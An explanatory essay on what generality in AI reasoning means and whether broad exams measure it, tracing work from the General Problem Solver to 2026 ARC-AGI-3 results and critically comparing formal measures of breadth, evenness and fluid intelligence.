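# General reasoning in AI: what generality across subjects means, and whether broad expert exams measure it

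## Narrow skill, general reasoning and the multi-subject exam

General reasoning, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the ability of a single system to work out answers to many different kinds of problem. It is usually contrasted with narrow skill. A modern chess program beats every human player but cannot play draughts or add up a bill. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a passage of writing. It can answer questions about the nerves of the forearm, the law of contract and the metre of a Latin poem without any change to its code. Many people would say that the language model reasons generally and the chess program does not, but they can mean quite different things by that, and evidence for one meaning may have little to do with another.

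Here, a task is a kind of problem with a way of telling success from failure. Checkmating an opponent is a task, and so is picking the right diagnosis out of four. Tasks that share subject matter make up a domain, or subject, such as chemistry or law. Researchers compare systems on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, credits benchmarks with much of the progress in AI, because every team faces the same test and a run is easy to repeat. He also warns that teams who optimise for one score tend to take shortcuts on anything the score doesn't measure.

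A score is also distinct from the ability that the test's makers want to measure, which psychologists call the construct. A model might get 80% of a set of law questions right through legal reasoning or through memory for statutes, and the score is consistent with either.

### From the General Problem Solver to exams in dozens of subjects

Researchers have wanted a general system almost since the field began. In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the first version of the General Problem Solver, or GPS. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) explains that the core of the program dealt only with abstract "objects", the differences between them, and "operators" that turn one object into another. Given a starting object and a target, GPS compared the two, picked out a difference, looked for an operator relevant to that difference, applied it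 and compared again. If the operator could not be applied to the object, GPS set a new subgoal of changing the object so that it could. One of Newell's sample problems was to turn the formula "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". The two are logically equivalent, but their parts are in a different order and one has an "or" where the other has an "if", so GPS had to find permitted rewritings that remove those differences.

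The core of GPS contained nothing specific to logic. Programmers supplied the facts and operators for each class of problem separately, in what Newell called a task environment. The 1963 version had two complete task environments, one for symbolic logic and one for the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. The core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory, the logic part 2,100 and the river puzzle 900. Before GPS could attempt a new class of problem, programmers had to write more code and data, which in these two cases came to between a fifth and almost half the size of the core.

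John McCarthy, another founder of the field, gave his 1971 Turing Award lecture on generality but never published it. In his draft, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, he observed that much research had gone into programs for particular activities, such as playing chess or proving theorems, and called for work on a system that could tackle "any problem doable by a human". In a written postscript, McCarthy (1987) judged the problem almost as unsolved as before. He thought GPS had failed as a general solver because most problems do not take the form of turning one expression into another, and because most of the knowledge people use to solve them does not reduce easily to rules of that form. But he credited it as the first system to separate the machinery of goals and subgoals from the particular domain. Drew McDermott had been harsher in 1976, writing that "Local Feature-Guided Network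 Searcher" would have been a better name for GPS (quoted in a Calvin University programming exercise).

McCarthy gave examples of how programs lacked generality. A small addition to the idea behind a program often required rewriting the whole program, starting with its data structures. The medical program MYCIN contained many rules for inferring which bacterium was making a patient ill, but its notation could not express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow in the body. Programs like MYCIN also could not work out why canning is safe. They could apply the rule "a sealed container is sterile if all the bacteria in it are dead" only to bacteria that someone had listed individually, but canning is safe because heat kills all the bacteria, listed or not.

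Meanwhile, the field went on "tackling one task after another", as Newell (1983) put it in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*. He dates a swing towards generality to between 1965 and 1975. By then, programs could prove theorems and balance assembly lines, but they could not manage the trivial things that people call common sense, and researchers turned to toy problems such as how a monkey might reach a bunch of bananas. By 1975, interest had moved on to expert systems like MYCIN, which relied on large stores of knowledge about one domain. Work on chess also continued, and the successful programs of that time examined about a million positions for each move.

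Chollet explains why success at chess suggests wider ability in a person but not in a program, although it once seemed to in both. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn something else. A program's designers can build the skill in directly or obtain it with unlimited training data. Chollet concludes that skill at a given task cannot demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range. This conclusion depends on his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Marvin Minsky's looser 1968 definition covered any machine performance that would require intelligence in a human, so a chess program easily meets it. But such a program fails the standard that Chollet takes from McCarthy, by way of the researcher José Hernández-Orallo, which requires machines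 to do tasks that they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for.

Language models made it practical to test one system across many subjects, because a single model could attempt questions in any subject that people write about, with no new task environment for each. Around 2020, researchers began to test single models on dozens of subjects at once. The best-known result was MMLU, a set of four-choice questions from academic and professional subjects. Epoch AI's *MMLU*, a short guide from a group that tracks AI progress, notes that many of the questions require recalling facts, applying definitions or light reasoning, and that developers often use the score as a headline indicator of general knowledge. General knowledge and general reasoning are different constructs, but a single percentage makes it easy to mistake one for the other. Leading models later saturated MMLU, meaning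 that the best systems scored so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separated them. Harder multi-subject exams followed, including Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 expert-written questions in over a hundred subjects.

As of December 2026, the leading systems are reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their achievements extend to research mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It also mentions a reported formalization, in the proof-checking language Lean 4, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Models also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Yet they still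 fail now and then at things most people find easy. Several models from different companies gave the wrong number when shown a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of those at the front had no steam rising from them. A current language model's limits are harder to guess from its successes than those of a chess program, which are easy to state.

### Five meanings of "general"

Specialists who try to grade generality do not all grade the same thing. *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of criteria for AI agents (2026), sets two scales side by side. Morris and colleagues, in 2023, looked for a minimum level of performance across tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in 2025, objected that this work treated systems as either narrow or general, and proposed five levels according to how many tasks a system masters and how diverse they are. At the top level an agent can do everything in the whole range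 of human cognitive tasks. Both scales concern what a system succeeds at. People who say that a system "reasons generally" often have in mind something about how it succeeds, or why. At least five meanings are in use:

1. Wide success, or breadth, means that a system succeeds at a large range of tasks, as when one model passes exams in anatomy, law and classics.
2. Even success means that its results vary little between abilities, or between tasks of equal difficulty. A model that solves eight in ten moderately hard problems in each of three subjects is more even than one that solves all ten in two of them and four in the third.
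3. Reasoning apart from knowledge means that the system can draw the right conclusion from what the question supplies, without having met the facts before. Working out who inherits a farm under the invented laws of an invented country is a test of it.
4. Transfer means that learning in one domain improves performance in another. If a model trains only on programming and afterwards solves more problems in formal logic, that gain is transfer.
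5. A common factor, or general factor, is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across different tests. There would be evidence of one if the models that did best in anatomy also tended to do best in law and classics, and the weak ones were weak throughout.

The first, second and fifth of these all appear in a paper by Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025). *On the Measure of a Model* recommends generality as the proper basis for evaluating AI, and first defines a model's generality as its expected performance over an environment of tasks. If *f*(*t*) is the model's score on task *t*, from 0 to 1, then its generality is the mean of *f*(*t*) over tasks drawn from that environment. This mean measures breadth, but it can hide uneven performance. If three sports count equally, a robot that scores 0.9 at handball, 0.9 at badminton and 0.3 at polo has a mean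 of 0.7, and so does a robot that scores 0.7 at all three. Dhar and colleagues recognise this, and later in the paper they measure generality by how tightly success is concentrated along a scale of difficulty. That second measure is closer to evenness, so the paper uses "generality" in two senses.

Dhar and colleagues take the three sports from their own thought experiment about the common factor. One engineer builds a robot to do well on average at all three. Another settles in advance on handball and badminton, and that robot fails at polo. A third assumes that a hidden "athletic intelligence" underlies performance in every sport and tries to build it. Only the first engineer succeeds. The story shows that a builder can aim at wide success, and a tester can measure it, without first deciding whether one trait underlies it. It is not evidence that no such trait exists, because Dhar and colleagues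 stipulate the outcome.

An imagined system makes the other distinctions easier to see. Suppose engineers build a system around a database of old exam questions and answers in fifty subjects. Given a four-choice question, it returns the answer to the most similar stored question, or picks an option at random if none is close enough. If the database covers 80% of what examiners are likely to set in each subject, the system gets those questions right and guesses a quarter of the rest correctly, for a score of about 85% in every subject. Its performance is therefore both broad and even across subjects.

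If the engineers now delete the mathematics questions, the score in mathematics drops to 25%, the level expected from guessing, but the average over all fifty subjects drops only from 85% to 83.8%. Breadth is nearly unchanged but evenness is lost, and a reader who saw only the average would have little reason to suspect it.

With the mathematics restored, the system still does no reasoning of the third kind. Suppose the database holds a question about the dose of a drug for a 60-kilogram patient, at 2 milligrams per kilogram, with the answer 120 milligrams. If an examiner changes only the weight, to 75 kilograms, the right answer becomes 150 milligrams, but the closest stored question is still the old one, so the system returns 120. There is also no transfer between subjects, so if the engineers add ten thousand chemistry questions, the chemistry score will rise but the law score will not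 change.

A strong common factor can appear among systems that do not reason at all and that carry nothing over from one subject to another. The engineers could sell four editions of the system, with databases that cover 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the likely questions in every subject. On average, the editions would score 40%, 55%, 70% and 85% in each subject. One dimension, the size of the database, would account for practically all the variation in their scores.

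A program could also reason well without knowing much. A second imagined program knows no anatomy, law or chemistry, but it can solve any puzzle whose rules the question states in full, including the inheritance problem under invented laws. It would have to guess on a four-choice exam made up entirely of factual questions, and would score about 25%. Ranking the two systems by that exam would put the database far ahead, even though only the second program can reason.

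## Breadth and evenness of success

To measure breadth, a tester needs a list of tasks and a weight for each, with the weights adding up to 1. Multiplying a system's score on each task by the task's weight and adding the results gives its expected success, written E[*f*(*t*)]. Dhar and colleagues call this mean "generality". They ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks but don't specify the weights, and changing the weights can change which of two systems comes out as broader.

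Suppose one system scores 0.9 at programming and 0.5 at translation, and another scores 0.6 at programming and 0.85 at translation. With equal weights, the second system leads by 0.725 to 0.70. If programming counts for 60%, the first leads by 0.74 to 0.70. The order switches when programming has more than about 54% of the weight. A software company and a translation agency could reasonably choose different weights. In an exam, a subject's weight usually depends on how many questions it has.

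Nobody can test a system on every task, so the mean has to be estimated from a sample. Dhar and colleagues argue that testing on *n* tasks instead of one shrinks the error of the estimate by a factor of about √*n*, which is a good reason to test on many tasks. But the final bound in their proof also shrinks with the number of questions per task, which wrongly implies that more questions on the same tasks can replace more tasks. If a system's true scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2, a sample of 25 tasks leaves a standard error of at least 0.2/√25 = 0.04, however many questions each task has. Halving that error takes 100 tasks.

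### Counting every environment a computer can describe

One way to avoid picking tasks is to include all of them. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) first define intelligence informally as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", based on features shared by ten earlier definitions. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number that tells the agent how well it is doing. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent guesses how many will land heads and wins the coins if it is right. Chess games and exam questions also fit this pattern. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose behaviour a computer program can describe, provided the total reward never exceeds 1.

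Their measure of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over all these environments *μ*. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer. Each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

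The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and the total has to stay finite. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Their example is the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone would continue it with 10, though the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. If simple environments carry most of the weight, an agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average.

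Narrow systems score low on this measure, as they should. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would earn a high reward in chess but very little in any other environment, and chess has a small weight because it is complex, so Deep Blue's total score would be very low. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations would score higher, because it learns something in a great many environments.

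Some papers object to giving simpler environments more weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

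*K* also cannot be computed. To prove that a program is the shortest one for its output, a tester would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those keep running, and no general method can tell whether such a program will eventually stop with the right output. A tester can bring the estimate of *K* closer to its true value by finding shorter programs, but can never know whether the estimate has reached it. Legg and Hutter therefore present their formula as a definition, not a test. They suggest approximating it by generating random environment programs, running the agent in each, and weighting its scores by the length of the programs. Legg and Veness (2011) took up that problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and noted that it is not straightforward.

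Even the exact measure would require a choice of weights, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and so on the reference computer. Switching computers changes each *K* by no more than a fixed number of bits, but Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the switch can still change which of two agents ranks higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple reference computers.

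Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference computer can have an enormous effect on an agent's score. For any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as always doing nothing, they construct a reference computer on which a very short program describes an environment that gives normal rewards while the agent obeys the rule, and none ever again once the agent breaks it. Because the program is so short, that environment gets most of the weight, and an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. By a similar construction, the theoretical agent that is best under one reference computer scores close to the minimum under another.

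Leike and Hutter regard these reference computers as unnatural, and nobody would choose one in good faith. But they report that nobody had found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. So whoever picks the reference computer for the universal measure is also choosing how to weight the tasks. Weighting all logically possible tasks equally would not help either, because every learning method then does equally well on average, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Any measure of breadth depends on which tasks someone selected, and a claim of breadth is hard to interpret without knowing that selection.

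### How success falls off with difficulty

Two systems with the same average score can behave very differently, even when everyone agrees on the tasks and their weights. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) describes two hypothetical agents that each answer 15 of 24 questions correctly, a mean of 0.625, with the questions split into six tasks of four. One agent answers at least one question correctly in every task, and the other fails two tasks completely, so the first looks more even.

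Sorting the questions by difficulty reverses the comparison. The agent with two failed tasks consistently answered the easy questions correctly but did worse on the hard ones. The other agent missed questions at every level of difficulty and got nothing right in one of the four subject areas.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore call an agent fully general if it covers all tasks up to some level of difficulty. A system that can do only simple things can be general in this sense, so long as it can do all of them. Their measure starts from a curve, *ψ*(*h*), which gives the agent's average success on tasks of difficulty *h*. Three quantities follow from it:

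- Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve, ∫*ψ*(*h*) d*h*.
- Spread, *S*, is √(2*M* − Ψ²), where *M* = ∫*h* *ψ*(*h*) d*h*. *M* is larger when more of the agent's successes lie at high difficulties.
- Generality is 1/*S*.

For a given capability, *M* is smallest when a system succeeds on the easiest tasks and fails all the harder ones, in which case 2*M* equals Ψ². If the system fails some easy tasks but makes up for them by succeeding on harder ones, *M* increases, and so does the spread.

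A system that solves everything up to difficulty *h*₀ and nothing beyond has a curve that is 1 from 0 to *h*₀ and 0 after that, so Ψ = *h*₀ and *M* = *h*₀²/2. The spread is √(*h*₀² − *h*₀²) = 0, which makes its generality infinite. Raising *h*₀ increases the system's capability without changing its generality. The system is also predictable, because anyone who has seen it solve one task knows that it will solve every easier one.

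Dhar and colleagues credit their second measure of generality to the 2021 work, but they print a different formula for spread. Theirs is *S*² = ∫(*h* − *h̄*)² *ψ*(*h*) d*h*, where *h̄* is the average difficulty of the tasks at which the system succeeds. For the system that solves everything up to *h*₀, *h̄* is *h*₀/2 and *S*² is *h*₀³/12, so this spread grows with the system's ability. Dividing by the area under the curve, as one would for an ordinary variance, gives *h*₀²/12, which still grows. The table shows both formulas applied to five invented systems, on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

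| What the system solves | Capability | Spread, 2021 formula | Spread, 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.23 |
| Everything up to difficulty 10 | 10 | 0 | 9.13 |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 6.45 |
| Only tasks between difficulties 9 and 10 | 1 | 4.24 | 0.29 |

The specialist that fails everything below difficulty 9 is the most general of the five under the 2025 formula, and the system that solves every task is the least general. Dhar and colleagues clearly intend the opposite. They describe a small spread as success on the easier tasks followed by a clean decline, which is what the 2021 formula measures, so the 2025 formula as printed is probably a mistake.

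It also makes their two uses of "generality" conflict. If the tasks are spaced evenly from difficulty 0 to 10, the system that stops at difficulty 2 has a mean success of 0.2 and the one that solves everything has a mean of 1. But by 1/*S* as printed, the weaker system scores 1.22 and the stronger one 0.11.

A system that solves nothing has a capability and a spread of 0, so its generality under the 2021 measure is formally infinite too. Generality in this sense is therefore informative only alongside capability.

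Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to real results and identified specialists that an average score would miss. They compared 48 people and 12 computer programs on puzzles that involve finding a missing letter in a series, and rated each puzzle's difficulty by a variant of Kolmogorov complexity. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved hard series built on such progressions but missed easy ones that followed other patterns.

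The results depend on how the tester measures difficulty, though. In another experiment, 419 programs sorted iris flowers into three species. When difficulty was defined by how many of a flower's ten nearest neighbours in the data belonged to other species, the more capable programs tended to be less general (a correlation of −0.32). When it was defined by the number of questions a decision tree needs to classify the flower, that tendency disappeared (a correlation of 0.11). A different program also came out as the most general. The problem is worse for a system that answers questions in both law and chemistry, because the tester needs a single scale for comparing the difficulty of legal and chemical problems.

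### Ten abilities, and whether one can make up for another

Testing whether an AI is equally good across abilities requires a list of them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human test scores. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score.

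| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023), out of 10 | GPT-5 (2025), out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip under several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
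| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story read the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech or repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile jagged. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none in storing new memories. Its scores also varied within abilities. It scored 7 for on-the-spot reasoning, with full marks for deduction, half marks for induction, and none for adaptation, which is the ability to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. These scores are from 2025 and do not describe later models, such as GPT-5.5, which Kelly and colleagues used in 2026.

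The list of abilities and their weights are again choices. Hendrycks and colleagues give all ten abilities the same weight to favour breadth, and leave out physical skills and specialised professional know-how. Someone who cared mainly about office work might give rhythm and reaction time no weight. The framework also describes kinds of task instead of fixing a set of questions, so assessors have to judge whether a model can do each kind.

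The total of 57% is an arithmetic mean, so ten points in one ability can make up for zero in another. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's 0 for memory storage makes the whole mean 0. If GPT-5 had scored 1 out of 10 for memory storage, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 49%, while its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 58%. The geometric mean of the other nine abilities is 58%, so the memory storage score accounts for almost all of the difference between 57% and 0.

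Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean and proposes a compromise. The two means belong to one family, in which the overall score is

(the average of *s*^*p* over all abilities)^(1/*p*),

where *s* is the score in an ability. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and letting it approach 0 gives the geometric mean. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which punishes weak scores even more heavily. Fourati computes the overall score for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results. On this measure GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%. GPT-5 drops from 58% to 24%, starting from a total one point higher than the one in the table.

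Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth to keep them out of the formula, so GPT-5's geometric mean appears as 16% when its exact value is 0. Replacing them with one thousandth would have made it about 31%, and with one billionth about 8%. The final average, the coherence score, is less sensitive to this choice, since exact zeros would lower GPT-5's only from 24% to about 22%. But a zero in even one ability still lowers the score sharply. A system with perfect scores in nine abilities and exactly 0 in the tenth would have an arithmetic mean of 90% and a coherence score of about 36%.

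Fourati argues for severity on the grounds that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning uses working memory, and learning requires storing what was learned, so one weak component can hold back the whole system, as it can in engineering. An arithmetic mean hides this effect. A system could score 90% without being able to store any new long-term memories, and few people would consider it equal to an educated adult.

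This argument is convincing for work that draws on many abilities at once, but plenty of work doesn't. As a rough calculation, if GPT-5's ten scores were independent chances of success and a job required success with every ability involved, GPT-5 would succeed at 57% of jobs that require one randomly chosen ability, 31% of those that require two, and 17% of those that require three. It would fail every job that requires all ten. Real scores are not independent chances, but how much a high score should make up for a low one does seem to depend on how many abilities the work combines. It also depends on whether something else can fill the gap, as when a model without lasting memory writes notes to a file.

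Another weakness of the strict means is that they depend on how finely the tester divides the abilities. Fourati recalculates GPT-5's on-the-spot reasoning from its five parts, and the score drops from 70% to 19% or 5%, depending on whether the parts keep their original weights. Both scores would be 0 without the tiny number that stands in for zero, because GPT-5 scored no marks for adaptation. Fourati takes this to mean that even 24% is too generous. But almost any ability, in people as well as in AI, will contain a zero if a tester divides it finely enough.

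To support the stricter measure, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its 2025 results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is likewise close to its 6% on a hard set of language tasks. This evidence is weak because it covers only two models, and a percentage of puzzles solved is not on the same scale as a percentage of human ability. Fourati also applied the measure to 17 ordinary benchmarks and four models from 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and again found that models with similar averages could differ considerably in how even their scores were. Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence, and recommends reporting the arithmetic mean alongside the stricter measure. The ten separate scores are more useful than either number to a reader who wants to know what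 a system can be trusted with.

### Repeated success on easy tasks

A profile of ten scores still doesn't show unevenness between questions that look almost the same. Kelly and colleagues tested for this in *Humanity's First Exam*, the source of the coffee-mug question. They gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people would find easy, in 136 families of four closely related variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on single attempts. When the models had to succeed every time across a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

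The same five models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they could answer every question but did not do so every time. The gap between the two ways of scoring was 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent of the 18 models and 80.1 points for the least consistent. Of the remaining wrong answers, 73% were in visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did with text and symbols.

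Success rates naturally drop when every attempt has to succeed. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose failures are independent, will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. An office that uses a model for thousands of routine steps will therefore see regular failures, even if each step seems very likely to succeed.

The exam does not show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and only if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. The results are better evidence that the best models of 2026 still make such mistakes, and of where they make them, than of how common the mistakes are.

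On the 2021 measure, failure on an easy task counts for much more than failure on a hard one. A system that solves every task from difficulty 0 to 10 has a spread of 0. If it fails 3% of the tasks between difficulties 9 and 10, its spread rises to 0.17. If it instead fails 3% of the tasks between difficulties 0 and 1, its spread rises to 0.75, although its capability is 9.97 in both cases.

That calculation assumes that "easy" means easy for people, as it does in *Humanity's First Exam*. If testers rated difficulty by how often models fail, counting mugs in a photograph might rank as harder than a calculus problem, and the same models would look less jagged. A human scale is still more useful for deciding what to delegate, because people tend to assume that a system that can do calculus can also count mugs.

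## Reasoning apart from subject knowledge

A model can fail a question because it reasoned badly or because it never learned a fact the answer requires, and a score for breadth or evenness counts both failures alike. The psychologist Raymond Cattell, one of the three people the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is named after, called the two abilities involved fluid and crystallized. People use fluid ability to solve new problems, such as finding the next shape in an unfamiliar series, with little help from earlier learning. Crystallized ability is the knowledge and skill a person has already acquired, such as a large vocabulary or the rules of bookkeeping.

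Cattell thought that people build up crystallized ability by applying fluid ability to study and practice, which is one reason the two tend to go together. Language models acquire their knowledge by training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A large store of knowledge, like skill at chess, is therefore weaker evidence of fluid ability in a model than in a person.

### Skill that training data can buy

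Chollet argues that measures of machine intelligence should focus on fluid intelligence, because developers can raise a program's skill at a task by building in knowledge or supplying more data. With unlimited data from a video game, they could fill a lookup program like the imagined exam database with situations and good moves until it played as well as they wanted, but it would be no better at handling anything new.

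Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years of play. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet concludes that a fair measure has to take account of how much built-in knowledge and practice a system used. The test must also differ from the practice, or the system could succeed by repeating itself. For one task and one course of training, his formula gives a system

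value of the task × skill reached × *GD* / (*P* + *E*),

and its intelligence is the average of this over the possible courses of training and over a chosen range of tasks. The three letters stand for fractions of the shortest program that solves the task:

- *P*, prior knowledge, is the share of that program that the system's starting state already supplies.
- *E*, experience, is the share that relevant new information supplies during training. Repetition that adds nothing new does not count.
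- *GD*, generalization difficulty, is the share still missing when one combines the starting system with the simplest program that does perfectly in training.

If the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, a system might start with 100 of those bits, get 300 from training and have to work out the other 600 itself. Then *P* is 0.1, *E* is 0.3 and *GD* is 0.6, so the ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A second system might reach the same skill but start with 500 bits and get 300 from training. It has to work out only 200 itself, so its ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A system that got all 1,000 bits from its designers and its training would score 0, however skilful it was. The imagined database of old exam questions would therefore score 0 on the questions it had stored.

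Like Legg and Hutter's formula, this one relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it exactly. Chollet accepts that fully measuring prior knowledge is generally impractical, and he recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge. That advice is hard to follow with language models because nobody can say how many bits of their training text are relevant to a given puzzle. Whether that text counts as prior knowledge or as experience makes little difference, since the formula adds the two together.

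In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. By Chollet's formula, a physician with thirty years of practice would score lower on a new medical task than a student who reached the same skill with less prior knowledge. A patient would still want the physician, though the lower score is reasonable for a measure of learning.

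Expert reasoning may consist largely of well-organised knowledge. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chessboard for five seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the position. A master placed far more pieces correctly than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but lost that advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Much of the master's ability seems to depend on recognising familiar patterns, which a test without such patterns would not measure. The finding also counts against a contrast drawn in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), in which the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, held that the reasoning of AI models depends on their knowledge of a domain and that human reasoning does not.

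### Puzzles without subject knowledge

Chollet designed a test to go with his definition and called it the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. It is now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then sees a new first grid and has to draw the second, choosing its size and the colour of every cell. The answer counts only if it is exactly right. In one task, the first grid contains several small shapes and the answer is the shape that appears most often. In another, the test-taker has to extend a diagonal line until it meets a red obstacle, then make it bounce off.

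The tasks involve no language, schooling or pictures of real things, but they assume some knowledge. A test-taker needs to expect objects to hold together and persist, understand that some things pursue goals, count small quantities, and recognize that shapes have insides, outsides and symmetries. Chollet takes this list from a theory in developmental psychology about what people know innately, and he acknowledges that the exact list is unsettled. When he published the test, he had not established that success on it predicts success at anything else.

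The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024. The winner of a 2020 competition had reached about 20% by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In the 2024 competition, systems that kept training during the test reached 53.5%, and OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, then raised scores rapidly.

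ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 in the same format but with more rules to combine, so people took about five minutes per task instead of 30 seconds. The winning competition entry that year scored 24%, and ARC Prize listed the commercial model Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

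Some of that rise may come from practice on similar puzzles rather than better reasoning. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model in its reasoning matched the numbers in the grids to the right colours, such as 3 to green and 6 to magenta. The prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test, so the model's training data probably included ARC tasks. Developers can also have a model generate similar puzzles, potentially millions of them, check its own answers and train on the successful ones.

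The Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to make such practice less useful. It consists of 135 small games, 110 of them private and deliberately unlike the 25 public ones. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the aim, so the player has to discover both by trying things out. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

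Testers score each completed level by dividing the human baseline number of moves by the model's number and squaring the result, so a model that takes 20 moves where the baseline is 10 gets 25%. They stop a model at five times the human number, so any completed level earns at least 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A model that finished only the first level of every game would score 6.7% at the human pace and 0.27% at the slowest pace allowed. Four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% at launch, so they can hardly have got beyond the opening levels.

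The Foundation also reported that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person would not necessarily finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
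|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July, public games only | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

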